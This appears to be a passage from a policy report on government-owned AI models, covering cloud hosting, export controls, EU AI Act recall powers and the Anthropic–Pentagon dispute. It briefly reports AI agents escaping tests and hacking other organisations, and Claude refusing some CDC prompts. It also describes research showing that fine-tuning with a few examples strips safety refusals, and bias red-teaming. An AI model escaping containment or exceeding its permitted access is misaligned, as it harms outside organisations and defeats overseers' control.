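An order to the hyperscaler threatens the ministry much more than an order about the model. Sanctions on the ministry or its government would oblige the host to stop serving it, regardless of which model it ran or who held the weights. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips but don't clearly cover renting the same chips through the cloud, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The bill of that name is meant to close that gap, mainly against China. If it became law, BIS could in principle require a licence before a hyperscaler rented controlled chips to a foreign ministry, even one that owned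 its model. BIS might do so before the bill passes, given how it interpreted its existing powers in June.

The host's acceptable-use policy also applies to the model, as it does to anything a customer runs. The host is unlikely to enforce it against a benefits assistant, but could be more likely to do so against a model that helps the police analyse phone records, especially after a newspaper investigation. The host's commercial decisions can affect the model too, but it usually gives notice of them.

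In all of these cases the ministry would lose its machines but keep its model, whereas Fable 5's customers lost the model itself and could only wait or use another. A model the size of Apertus fits on two H100s, so an inexpensive reserve of a few chips in a government building could keep a reduced service running for caseworkers while the ministry looked for a new host. Such a reserve would not be enough for a country in the middle of a training run on thousands of rented chips, where the government might recover its last checkpoint but have nowhere to continue training.

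The ministry's choice of a second host should depend on which cause of a cutoff it fears. Another American cloud is a reasonable precaution against one company's rules or business plans, as Unit 8200's planned move to Amazon suggests. But it offers almost no protection against an order from the American government, which would probably apply to both companies at once. To guard against such an order, the ministry needs a host that isn't subject to American orders, or machines of its own.

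### What chip export controls add

Even a government with its own machines buys its chips from companies subject to American export law. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by private letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the government said it would grant licences. Like the order to Anthropic, the letter took effect at once, and the government reversed it within months. Unlike Fable 5, which stopped working everywhere, the H20s already in Chinese data centres kept working throughout.

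A state that owns its machines would therefore have time to react. Meta's records from training Llama 3 give a rough idea of how much. Over 54 days, faulty GPUs or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times on 16,384 chips. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would have been

(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

The real figure should be lower, because technicians can repair or restart some of the chips. At that rate, a supercomputer without spare parts could keep serving a model for years, though it would fall further behind newer machines each year. A ban on repairs and software updates would shorten that time, and so would the failure of something harder to replace than a single GPU, such as the network connecting the GPUs.

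The AI Diffusion Rule would also have limited most countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, unless they negotiated more. Eighteen close partners, including South Korea, were exempt from the cap, but Switzerland was not. The cap was several times the 11,000 chips in Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, but it also covered private buyers, so the Swiss government would have had to compete with Swiss companies for the chips allowed under it.

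Chip controls could cut off access faster if someone could turn chips off remotely. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches and should not have any. By then, American lawmakers had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, in order to catch smugglers. Verifying a chip's location doesn't let anyone turn it off, but a later law could require both location verification and a kill switch. A government buying machines it expects to use for five years can include a term in the purchase contract that bars the supplier from installing either without its consent, unless the law requires it.

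## Whether a government can stop its own model

Sometimes a government wants to stop a model it paid for, perhaps because the model gives dangerous advice or reveals personal data. The government can have up to five kinds of authority over the model, and each covers different people and copies.

| The government as | What it can order | Who has to obey | How quickly | Which copies escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
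| Owner of the weights | Stop, delete or replace the model | Its own staff and licensees | At once, for copies it holds | Published, leaked or stolen copies |
| Customer of the host | End its jobs, delete its files | Host | Minutes, if the control plane works | Backups and copies elsewhere |
| Funder | Withhold money, take back lent GPUs | Developer | Usually at the next instalment | Any copy that runs without public money |
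| Regulator | Fix the model or take it off the market | Developer, or whoever the law makes responsible | Days to months | Copies that company or body doesn't control |
| Sovereign over the territory | Switch off machines, block websites | Anyone in the country | Hours, with a legal basis and an address | Copies abroad, and those nobody has found |

Ownership and a hosting contract work best together. If the ministry of social affairs keeps its model's weights secret, an official with the right login can end the model's jobs within minutes. Deleting the host's backups takes longer, but the ministry can make them useless by destroying the decryption key, if nobody else has it. Destroying the key doesn't stop a machine that is already running the model, because the decrypted weights are in its memory, so someone still has to end the job.

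A state's authority over its territory also binds people who have no contract with it. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy with enough hardware could still run its R1 model, because the company had published the weights under a permissive licence.

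### What the EU can order

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose" models, a category that includes most foundation models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. National governments can't, because the Act gives the Commission exclusive powers over these models. The Dutch government could stop funding GPT-NL, but to get the model taken off the market, it would have to persuade the Commission to order it.

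Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the documents from the provider (usually the developer that puts the model on the market) are not enough to show it. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural regulation from July, adds that this access may include the weights, the hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's own employees can see. Outside auditors rarely get that much access. The provider has the duty to give it, but a public institute that rents its machines may have no right to let inspectors into the host's systems.

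Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request providers to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even €15 million exceeds GPT-NL's whole budget of €13.5 million, and a publicly funded provider would probably pay the fine with public money.

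These procedures take time. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives providers the procedural rights in EU product law. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases. Before being fined, a provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

The July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety. The Commission needs only a "prima facie finding of an infringement". A provider might challenge this power in court, because Articles 92, 93 and 101 of the Act don't mention interim measures.

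The Commission has moved slowly in an early case. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and was still assessing their replies on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research.

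### Public and open models under the Act

Article 3 defines a provider to include a "public authority, agency or other body". These rules cover a model only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free, so a university that publishes a model purely for research might dispute that they apply. The Swiss developers seem to accept them, since the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) names itself as the provider of Apertus 1.5 in the training data summary that the Act requires. But the institute is in Switzerland and lists no representative in the EU, which most open-source providers don't need, so the Commission could have trouble collecting a fine.

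Open models get only a small exemption. Article 53 frees their providers from two duties to write technical documentation, but not from having a copyright policy, publishing the training summary or cooperating with the authorities. Even this exemption ends if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training calculations. By the same estimate as for the first Apertus, the large version of Apertus 1.5, trained on 17 trillion tokens in total, took about

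6 × (70 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 7.1 × 10^24

That is 71% of the threshold. A model that used all of its 400 billion weights for each token would cross it after about 4 trillion tokens.

Below the threshold, a model can be dangerous without breaking any of these rules. Apertus could give lethal medical advice even if its copyright policy and training summary fully complied. Article 93 doesn't explicitly require an infringement before the Commission requests a withdrawal. The emergency power does, although the Commission would need that power most when a model had a dangerous fault.

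For the ministry's tuned model, the request might also go to the wrong organisation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that whoever modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Singapore's adaptation of Llama used about 1%. For a modification of that size, the Commission would send its request to the original developer, which has no access to the ministry's copy. However, the ministry's finished assistant counts as an "AI system", and a national authority can order the ministry to withdraw a system that presents a risk.

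### South Korea's version

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives a similar power to the science ministry, which also funds the national model contest. After an investigation, the minister can order an AI company to stop or correct a violation of the Act. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won (about $22,000), less than SK Telecom was spending on GPUs every eight hours in August 2025. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

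As in Europe, a dangerous model may not break any rules. The Act's safety duties for large models start at 10^26 training calculations, though it has separate rules for sensitive uses such as medicine. The ministry would probably get faster results as a funder, by taking back the GPUs it lends. Doing so would also mean admitting that it had backed a dangerous model, which gives it a reason to hesitate.

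### Why nobody can recall released weights

Article 3 defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, but it doesn't define recall for a model. If the weights are on other people's disks, the provider can't do any of these things. A copy works exactly like the original and runs without a connection to the developer. At two bytes per weight, the smaller Apertus model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

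In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the model WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people had already copied the files and put them back online, so the model stayed available even though Microsoft had removed everything it controlled.

Apertus has spread much further. Oleg Lavrovsky, its community lead, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative models, according to Ibrahim. One derivative is a version of Singapore's SEA-LION. If the Swiss developers found a fault in the weights, Singapore would have to decide whether to withdraw its own model.

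### What the developers can still do

The quickest remedy is to close the official services. CSCS could stop serving Apertus to Swiss academics, and Public AI could remove it from its free website. Casual users would mostly lose access, but other companies also host the model. LM Studio, which makes software for running models on personal computers, advises developers to search online for commercial Apertus hosting or download the model themselves.

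The developers can also delete their files from Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, and ask it to remove other people's copies, such as andreasmartin's *Apertus 1.5 8B (text-only conversion)*. Hugging Face might well agree if the danger were serious. But the developers would have no copyright claim against most of these copies, because the Apache 2.0 licence irrevocably lets anyone republish the model.

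A government could choose a licence that it can terminate, as Meta did for Llama. Honest companies would then have to delete the model when told to, though criminals would ignore the order. The government would probably lose the EU's open-source exemption, but that exemption covers little. The larger drawback is that users would again depend on an owner who could take the model away.

Contact details may be more useful than licence terms. People who download Apertus 1.5 from the official page have to share their email address and username with the developers, who could then warn them about a fault. The warning wouldn't reach anyone who got the model elsewhere.

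In its usage policy for the first version, quoted in a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the Swiss National AI Institute also promised an output filter that users should download and apply every six months. The filter would contain hashes of personal data that people had asked the developers to delete. A user's software could compare these with hashes of the words in each answer and delete any matches, without the list directly revealing anyone's name. The filter would miss misspelt names, and it couldn't catch dangerous advice, which a model can word in many ways.

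The filter doesn't seem to exist yet. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the official page for the newer model, "no output filter is provided". The developers instead remove the data from their training pipeline, release new weights at least twice a year and advise users to update every six months. Users don't have to follow this advice, and one who did could still run a faulty version for nearly six months after the correction came out.

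### A fault at midnight

If a ministry discovers that its AI benefits assistant has been telling sick people to stop taking their medicine, the ministry's options depend on which kind of model it uses.

| | Served model, secret weights | Same model, open weights | Rented foreign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first few minutes | End the jobs, or go back to an earlier version | The same, for its own service | Close its own access |
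| If the ministry's login fails | Phone the host | Phone the host | Cut the connection from its own application |
| The next morning | Correct the model, check the host's copies | Remove the files, warn users, publish a correction | Ask the company for a correction, complain to the Commission |
| Who decides whether the faulty version survives | Ministry, unless someone has copied it | Everyone who has a copy | Company, or a state with power over it |
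| What may still be running | A copy the host kept or someone stole | Other people's services and derivatives | The same model, for other customers |
| If the host shuts the service down instead | Ministry moves its weights to another host | Other copies keep running | Ministry has to find another model |

The ministry can stop its own assistant quickly in all three cases, as long as someone with the authority to do it is on duty. Going back to an earlier version is often better than switching everything off, but the ministry can only do that if it has kept a version it knows doesn't have the same fault. Stopping the assistant doesn't undo the advice it has already given, so the ministry needs logs to find and warn the people who received it.

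The EU's power is most effective against a rented model, because one company controls every copy and can disable them all in an evening, as Anthropic did in June. It is least effective against a published model, including one that a government paid for.

### Continuity against recall

The copies that keep a model available when a host shuts it down also keep it available when the government tries to shut it down. Lu and colleagues write that an open model benefits from outside testing and improvements but also allows malicious tuning, whereas a closed one leaves the government in "total control" of its intellectual property and security. "Total control" is an overstatement if the government stores the weights on a private host's machines, though it would still have far fewer copies to worry about than with an open model.

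A simple calculation shows how the number of copies matters. If each of n operators obeys a request to stop with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them stop is p^n. For the 70 known deployments of Apertus, with p at 99%, that is

0.99^70 ≈ 0.49

If each of three hosts under contract had a 99% chance of stopping the model when told to, the chance of a complete stop would be 0.99^3, or 97%. Three hosts also provide most of the protection against a cut-off. If each had a 10% chance of cutting off the ministry in a given year, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.1^3, or one in a thousand. This assumes that the causes are unrelated, which would be wrong for three American hosts facing the same American order. Beyond the first few well-chosen hosts, each new copy adds little protection against a cut-off but makes a complete stop less likely.

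A government that mainly wants to keep its service running can therefore leave the weights unpublished and give copies to a few hosts in different jurisdictions, requiring them to stop running the model on request. It would give up the outside scrutiny and reuse that Switzerland wanted from Apertus.

Publishing Apertus was probably still the right choice. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Criminals would lose little if it disappeared, because they could use a stronger open model. The ministry's model is different because the ministry tuned it on old correspondence with citizens. If the ministry published the weights and someone later found a way to extract names and medical details from them, it could not take the weights back.

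## Disputes over whose safety rules apply

A ministry that keeps its weights secret can still find that other people's rules apply to its model. The company whose model it adapted may have attached a licence, and the host has an acceptable-use policy, a contractual list of the uses it forbids. A use is allowed only if the law and everyone in this chain allow it:

permitted uses = Law ∩ Owner ∩ Licence ∩ Host

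The intersection (∩) contains only what all the sets have in common, so each party can remove uses, but none can restore a use that another has removed. If the ministry of social affairs wants its benefits assistant to refuse all questions about medicines, it can train or instruct the assistant to refuse them, and the host has no reason to object. But the host can refuse any use it forbids, and owning the weights helps the ministry only because it can take them elsewhere.

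Privacy is the main area where an owner can't always add a stricter rule. Under its 2025 terms, Microsoft could keep prompts sent to OpenAI's models on its cloud for up to 30 days to check for abuse, unless it had approved an exemption. To keep outsiders from storing citizens' questions, a ministry would need that exemption or would have to run its own model on rented chips.

### Where the rules enter

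| Where the rule sits | Who sets it | Whether the ministry can change it on rented machines |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer of the base model | Only by adding data or training from scratch |
| Post-training | Developer of the base model, then the ministry | Yes, if it has the weights |
| Standing instructions and filters | Whoever runs the application or the managed service | Yes on rented chips, partly on a managed service |
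| Base model's licence | Developer of the base model | No, but it can change base models |
| Acceptable-use policy | Host | Only by negotiating or moving |

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Because the CDC did not have the model's weights, it had to ask for a fix and could not retrain the model itself.

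### What the cloud companies forbid

The large cloud companies set fairly few rules for customers who rent chips and more for customers who use their managed AI services. The table compares the terms they published in 2025.

| | Rented chips | Managed model services | Filters on the managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No illegal activity, violations of others' rights, incitement to violence, child abuse material, attacks on networks or spam | Also no deliberate disinformation, and no lethal weapon functions without human authorisation or control | Customer sets up its own, but Amazon also runs automated abuse detection |
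| Microsoft | No illegal use, violations of others' rights, hacking or spam | Also a code of conduct for AI services | On by default for OpenAI's models; turning them off needs Microsoft's approval |
| Google | No illegal use, violations of others' rights, malware or spam | Also a separate policy on generative AI | Customer can loosen most of those on Gemini, but not the one for child abuse material |

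When models run on rented chips, these lists matter more for a police model that analyses phone records than for a benefits assistant. The host initially decides what "violating others' rights" means, but the police may be acting legally under their own country's law. Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli intelligence unit shows that a host may act on its own interpretation.

Which rules apply also depends on the type of service a government rents. Amazon's responsible AI policy covers its machine-learning services, so Britain's Department for Business and Trade probably accepted that policy's additional rules when it put its "self-hosted" models on SageMaker, even though it used none of Amazon's own models. If it had installed the same open models on plain rented servers, fewer of Amazon's rules would have applied, but it would have had to write more of its own.

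A government can ask for a contract that fixes the host's policy as of the day of signing and names the government's intended uses. This protects the government better than a general promise of "full control", since hosts normally reserve the right to change their policies.

### What a base model brings with it

Chavez reports that Singapore's SEA-LION developers worried about a "West Coast American bias" in American models, and about the models' guardrails as well as their data. They have still built several versions of SEA-LION on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Their own training can change a model's answers, but not the terms under which Meta or Google released it.

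Meta's licence for Llama bans military and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American agencies and contractors, and by September 2025 it had extended the exception to allies including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of the EU and NATO, but not to Singapore. Meta therefore decided which governments could use a Llama-based model for defence, regardless of who had paid to adapt it. Google's terms for Gemma 2 required anyone who passed on an adapted version to bind the next user to Google's restrictions.

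Singapore avoided these limits by building on Alibaba's Qwen, which was released under a permissive licence. But Chinese law requires chatbots to follow "core socialist" values, according to Chavez, and Qwen's weights may still reflect some of them. Taiwan's government instead spent $7.4 million on TAIDE, a model that combines Meta's Llama with Taiwanese government and media data, partly to counter the influence of Chinese chatbots.

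Another Taiwanese case shows that a model can adopt a foreign norm without anyone choosing it. In 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test version of a model for traditional Chinese text. Asked "What is National Day?", it gave China's date, 1 October, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October. The developers blamed unexpected uses and language models' tendency to make things up, and Chavez thinks training data from China probably made the errors worse. Testing the model on questions about Taiwan before release would have helped. A different cloud contract would not have, because a public body had made the model and no host had interfered with it.

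Adapting a model can also weaken safety rules the government wanted to keep. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on an ordinary set of harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 0.3% to about 16%. A ministry that tunes a model on old benefits letters should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if the original developer's results were excellent.

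### Whether a public model follows its own norms

Switzerland has written down its norms more fully than most. Its opt-out rule for websites applies to the training data, so it holds wherever Apertus runs. Its charter, applied in post-training, covers accuracy, respect, conflicts between values and the prevention of harm, and draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building. The Swiss chose this standard but used other developers' models to grade Apertus's answers against it.

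The grading gives some reason to expect answers that follow the charter, but it isn't independent evidence, because a model can learn to score well on the questions it trained on and behave differently on others. A better test would have people from different parts of the country judge answers to new questions about contested Swiss issues, in each national language, without knowing which model had answered. The test would have to be large. If Apertus broke its charter in 2% of sensitive answers, a test of 100 questions would have about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of finding no violations, and a fault in only one language would be even easier to miss.

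For smaller languages, basic tests may not exist. Lu and colleagues write that the SEA-LION team found no good evaluation sets for Lao or Khmer, or for regional conversations in Malay and Tagalog, and had to create a new benchmark, SEA-HELM. Local experts have to write or adapt much of the material by hand. Using another language model as the judge is cheaper, but Lu and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem because the judge also needs to understand the language.

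In late 2024, Singapore had more than 300 people from nine Asian countries try to draw biased answers, in English and in their own languages, from SEA-LION, Llama, Claude and Aya, a model from the Canadian company Cohere. More of the successful attempts were in regional languages than in English. The exercise aimed to find kinds of bias rather than to rank the models, so it doesn't settle whether SEA-LION avoids the American slant its developers complained of. It does show that a model's safety score in English is a poor guide to how it treats someone who writes in Thai.

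There is still little evidence that public models follow distinctive national norms. Switzerland's requirements for Apertus are much easier to establish than how often the model's outputs meet them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest test of whose rules prevail is the US government's use of a private model, Anthropic's Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. In July 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

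In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

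The department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record connect this to the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

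On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

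Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave those that needed time to replace it up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, the health department and others began to end their use of Claude. Early in March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and his department gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

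The government didn't act consistently. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, because Congress has given a different court the job of reviewing each kind of designation.

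| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Bad motive | Needed | Not needed |
| Free speech | Government punished Anthropic for its criticism | Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
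| Notice | Anthropic should have had it first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had dropped the main technical claim its case had rested on, that Anthropic had a back door into Claude. Nobody disputed that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The usage policy was a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Lin noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but ruled that it couldn't punish Anthropic across the whole government and the defence industry for the company's public criticism.

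In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered what Anthropic might do in the future. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reason to exclude Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training and that the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber". The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that they were irrelevant under the 2018 law.

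That is a persuasive description of dependence. A customer can freeze the version it has, and the department and outside cloud companies tested each new version before putting it into service, so they would probably have noticed if one refused more tasks. But their only option then would have been to keep the old model while other countries' armed forces moved on to better ones.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the "supply chain risk" law covered deceptive acts, not a contractor's open and honest enforcement of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

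The Washington ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government had also appealed against an earlier, temporary order from the California court.

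Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions and the department would not accept limits on its freedom of action, so the department stopped being a customer and lost the use of the model.

### If the state had owned the weights

With its own model weights, the department could have trained the next version itself and had no supplier to argue with, but it would still have needed a host to run the model. Anthropic had a rule about how its model could be used but no way to shut the model off, whereas a host that objects to a customer's use can close the account. A government that replaces a licensed model with its own may therefore move from a supplier that can only object, and perhaps withhold the next version, to a host that can stop the current one.

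Most governments would also have less leverage than the Pentagon. The United States could threaten Anthropic with an order to supply Claude because the company is American, and it could damage Anthropic's other business because so many companies work for the military. If the ministry of social affairs had a dispute with a foreign hyperscaler, it could exclude the company from future tenders, but it couldn't compel the parent company to keep serving it. The ministry might also have nowhere else to run its model.

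### Should a company restrain a government?

The case for letting suppliers and hosts set limits is that the law often lags behind the technology. An "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as far as the law does, and a government can be the one that benefits most from a gap in the law. Amodei made this argument about surveillance, and civil-liberties groups, retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington. Company rules may also protect people who have no vote in the country concerned. For example, Microsoft's terms covered the Palestinians whose calls the Israeli unit stored, who had no way to change Israeli law.

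The reply is that restraint on a government should come from legislatures and courts, which citizens can influence and which have to explain their decisions. Company rules are also unstable. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and Anthropic itself loosened its terms for national-security customers. Company rules are weak protection, too, because a government can escape them by changing suppliers. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

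A company's rules can also reflect the politics of its home country. Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance covered only Americans. A European ministry would have even less reason to accept relying on an American company to protect its citizens' rights.

The reply is right that the main restraint should come from legislatures, but that doesn't oblige a company to sell whatever the law allows. Until legislatures act, a published limit that both sides accept before signing does little harm to democratic control, because the government can read it and choose another supplier. A host does much more harm by reinterpreting a vague clause halfway through the contract. Punishing a company for stating its limits openly, as Henderson feared, would probably encourage others to keep theirs vague.

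### When the government writes the rules

Like Anthropic, a government that publishes its model's weights can set rules for how other people use the model but can't switch it off. People who download the new Apertus from its official page have to accept an acceptable-use policy. But the Apache licence doesn't list forbidden uses, so someone who gets a copy elsewhere may never have agreed to the policy. Abu Dhabi put its restrictions into the licence for many of its Falcon models, which gives it a stronger claim in court.

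A publicly funded developer still has to find whoever breaks its rules. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama for intelligence work, despite Meta's ban on such use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but had no way to disable the copy. A publicly funded developer has less money for lawyers than Meta does. The refusals it trained into the model are little help, because anyone with the weights can train them out. Qi and colleagues removed most of the refusals from an OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

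Governments can pass laws that bind every user in their territory, whether or not the user accepted a licence. But this may be difficult in the United States. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

Private hosts may be the most practical enforcers. If someone uses Apertus on a rented server to commit fraud, the Swiss developers can report it to the cloud company, which can close the account the same day under its own acceptable-use policy. The developers would have no host to report to if the person ran the smaller Apertus model on a home computer.

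## Theoretical arguments about how much the public must own

A government that dislikes its host's rules, or fears losing its host, could own more of the computing infrastructure itself. Writers on public AI disagree about how much it needs to own. Some want the state to own most of the layers between the chips and the application, while others think good contracts and a few spare machines are enough. They rely largely on general principles and comparisons with other industries, because there is little evidence on what happens when a government has to move a large model away from its host.

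### Owning several layers

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) make the fullest case for public ownership in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper written for Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator and addressed to the US government. They want the government to build and run its own data centres and cloud, organise public data, train models and hire its own AI staff, though it would still buy its chips.

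The state would also regulate private AI companies like utilities. A rule of "structural separation" would stop a company from both providing infrastructure and competing with the customers who depend on it, as American law once stopped railways from owning the coal they carried. Chip makers and cloud companies would have to serve all customers on equal terms.

Their main argument is that depending on a sole supplier is risky, because it can raise its prices or withhold a service when its owner disagrees with a policy. They cite Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack. A government with its own machines may not need to use them much, because a supplier that knows the government could do the work itself has a reason to offer better terms. They also argue that a government that contracts everything out loses the people who could judge a contractor's offer.

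The argument about staff is the more convincing of the two, because it applies no matter who owns the machines. A ministry that can't test a model or read an access log gains little from owning a data centre. The argument about dependence is weaker outside the United States, since a mid-sized country has much less power than Washington to regulate Nvidia or Amazon. But some of the proposed rules would work elsewhere. Structural separation, for example, would have prevented SK Telecom from supplying GPUs to its rivals in South Korea's model contest.

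Ownership also brings a new risk, because a public machine depends on government budgets. Sitaraman and Parek (2025) note in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, a follow-up that compares national programmes, that Britain cut its funding for AI computing after the 2024 election. They also concede that public computing projects can entrench the dominant chip maker. The designers of Dawn, a supercomputer at Cambridge University, chose Intel's GPUs over Nvidia's partly to avoid this, since Intel's programming tools also work with other companies' chips.

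Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* that papers like Sitaraman and Pascal's often rely on ideas that are six months out of date. This doesn't refute the case for ownership, but a government that takes years to approve a data centre will end up with outdated machines too.

### What nationalising oil secured

Governments have taken a strategic industry back from foreign companies before. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare today's sellers of "sovereign AI" with the American and British oil companies in the 20th-century Middle East. Under concession agreements, these companies paid states royalties in return for exclusive rights to territories. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company (now BP) calculated royalties with complicated formulas, which turned a political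 dispute about who should control the oil into a technical one about calculations. In Saudi Arabia, Aramco, then an American company, presented itself as a partner in modernising the country, much as Nvidia does with governments now.

Nationalisation gave the producing countries legal ownership and a say over how much oil they sold, but not all the skills they needed. Foreign companies had mostly trained local workers to operate particular suppliers' machinery, while engineering and research stayed abroad, so the countries still depended on foreign experts. Even where new contracts gave a state more formal power, it had only "token authority" if it couldn't scrutinise the company's operations. Owning oil also didn't guarantee that a country could sell it. After Iran nationalised its industry in 1951, the British technicians left and a boycott stopped most of its exports.

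Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much technology a supplier really transfers, and counting skills that work with any vendor's tools separately from skills that work with only one. Their example is NeMo, Nvidia's software for building models. It is open source, but using it in production requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year, or $4.5 million a year for a cluster of 1,000 GPUs. A country could train thousands of developers on NeMo and still find it expensive to change supplier.

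They also recognise that the analogy has limits. The oil companies came to extract something already in the country, whereas AI companies come to sell something, and oil is tied to a place in a way that AI isn't.

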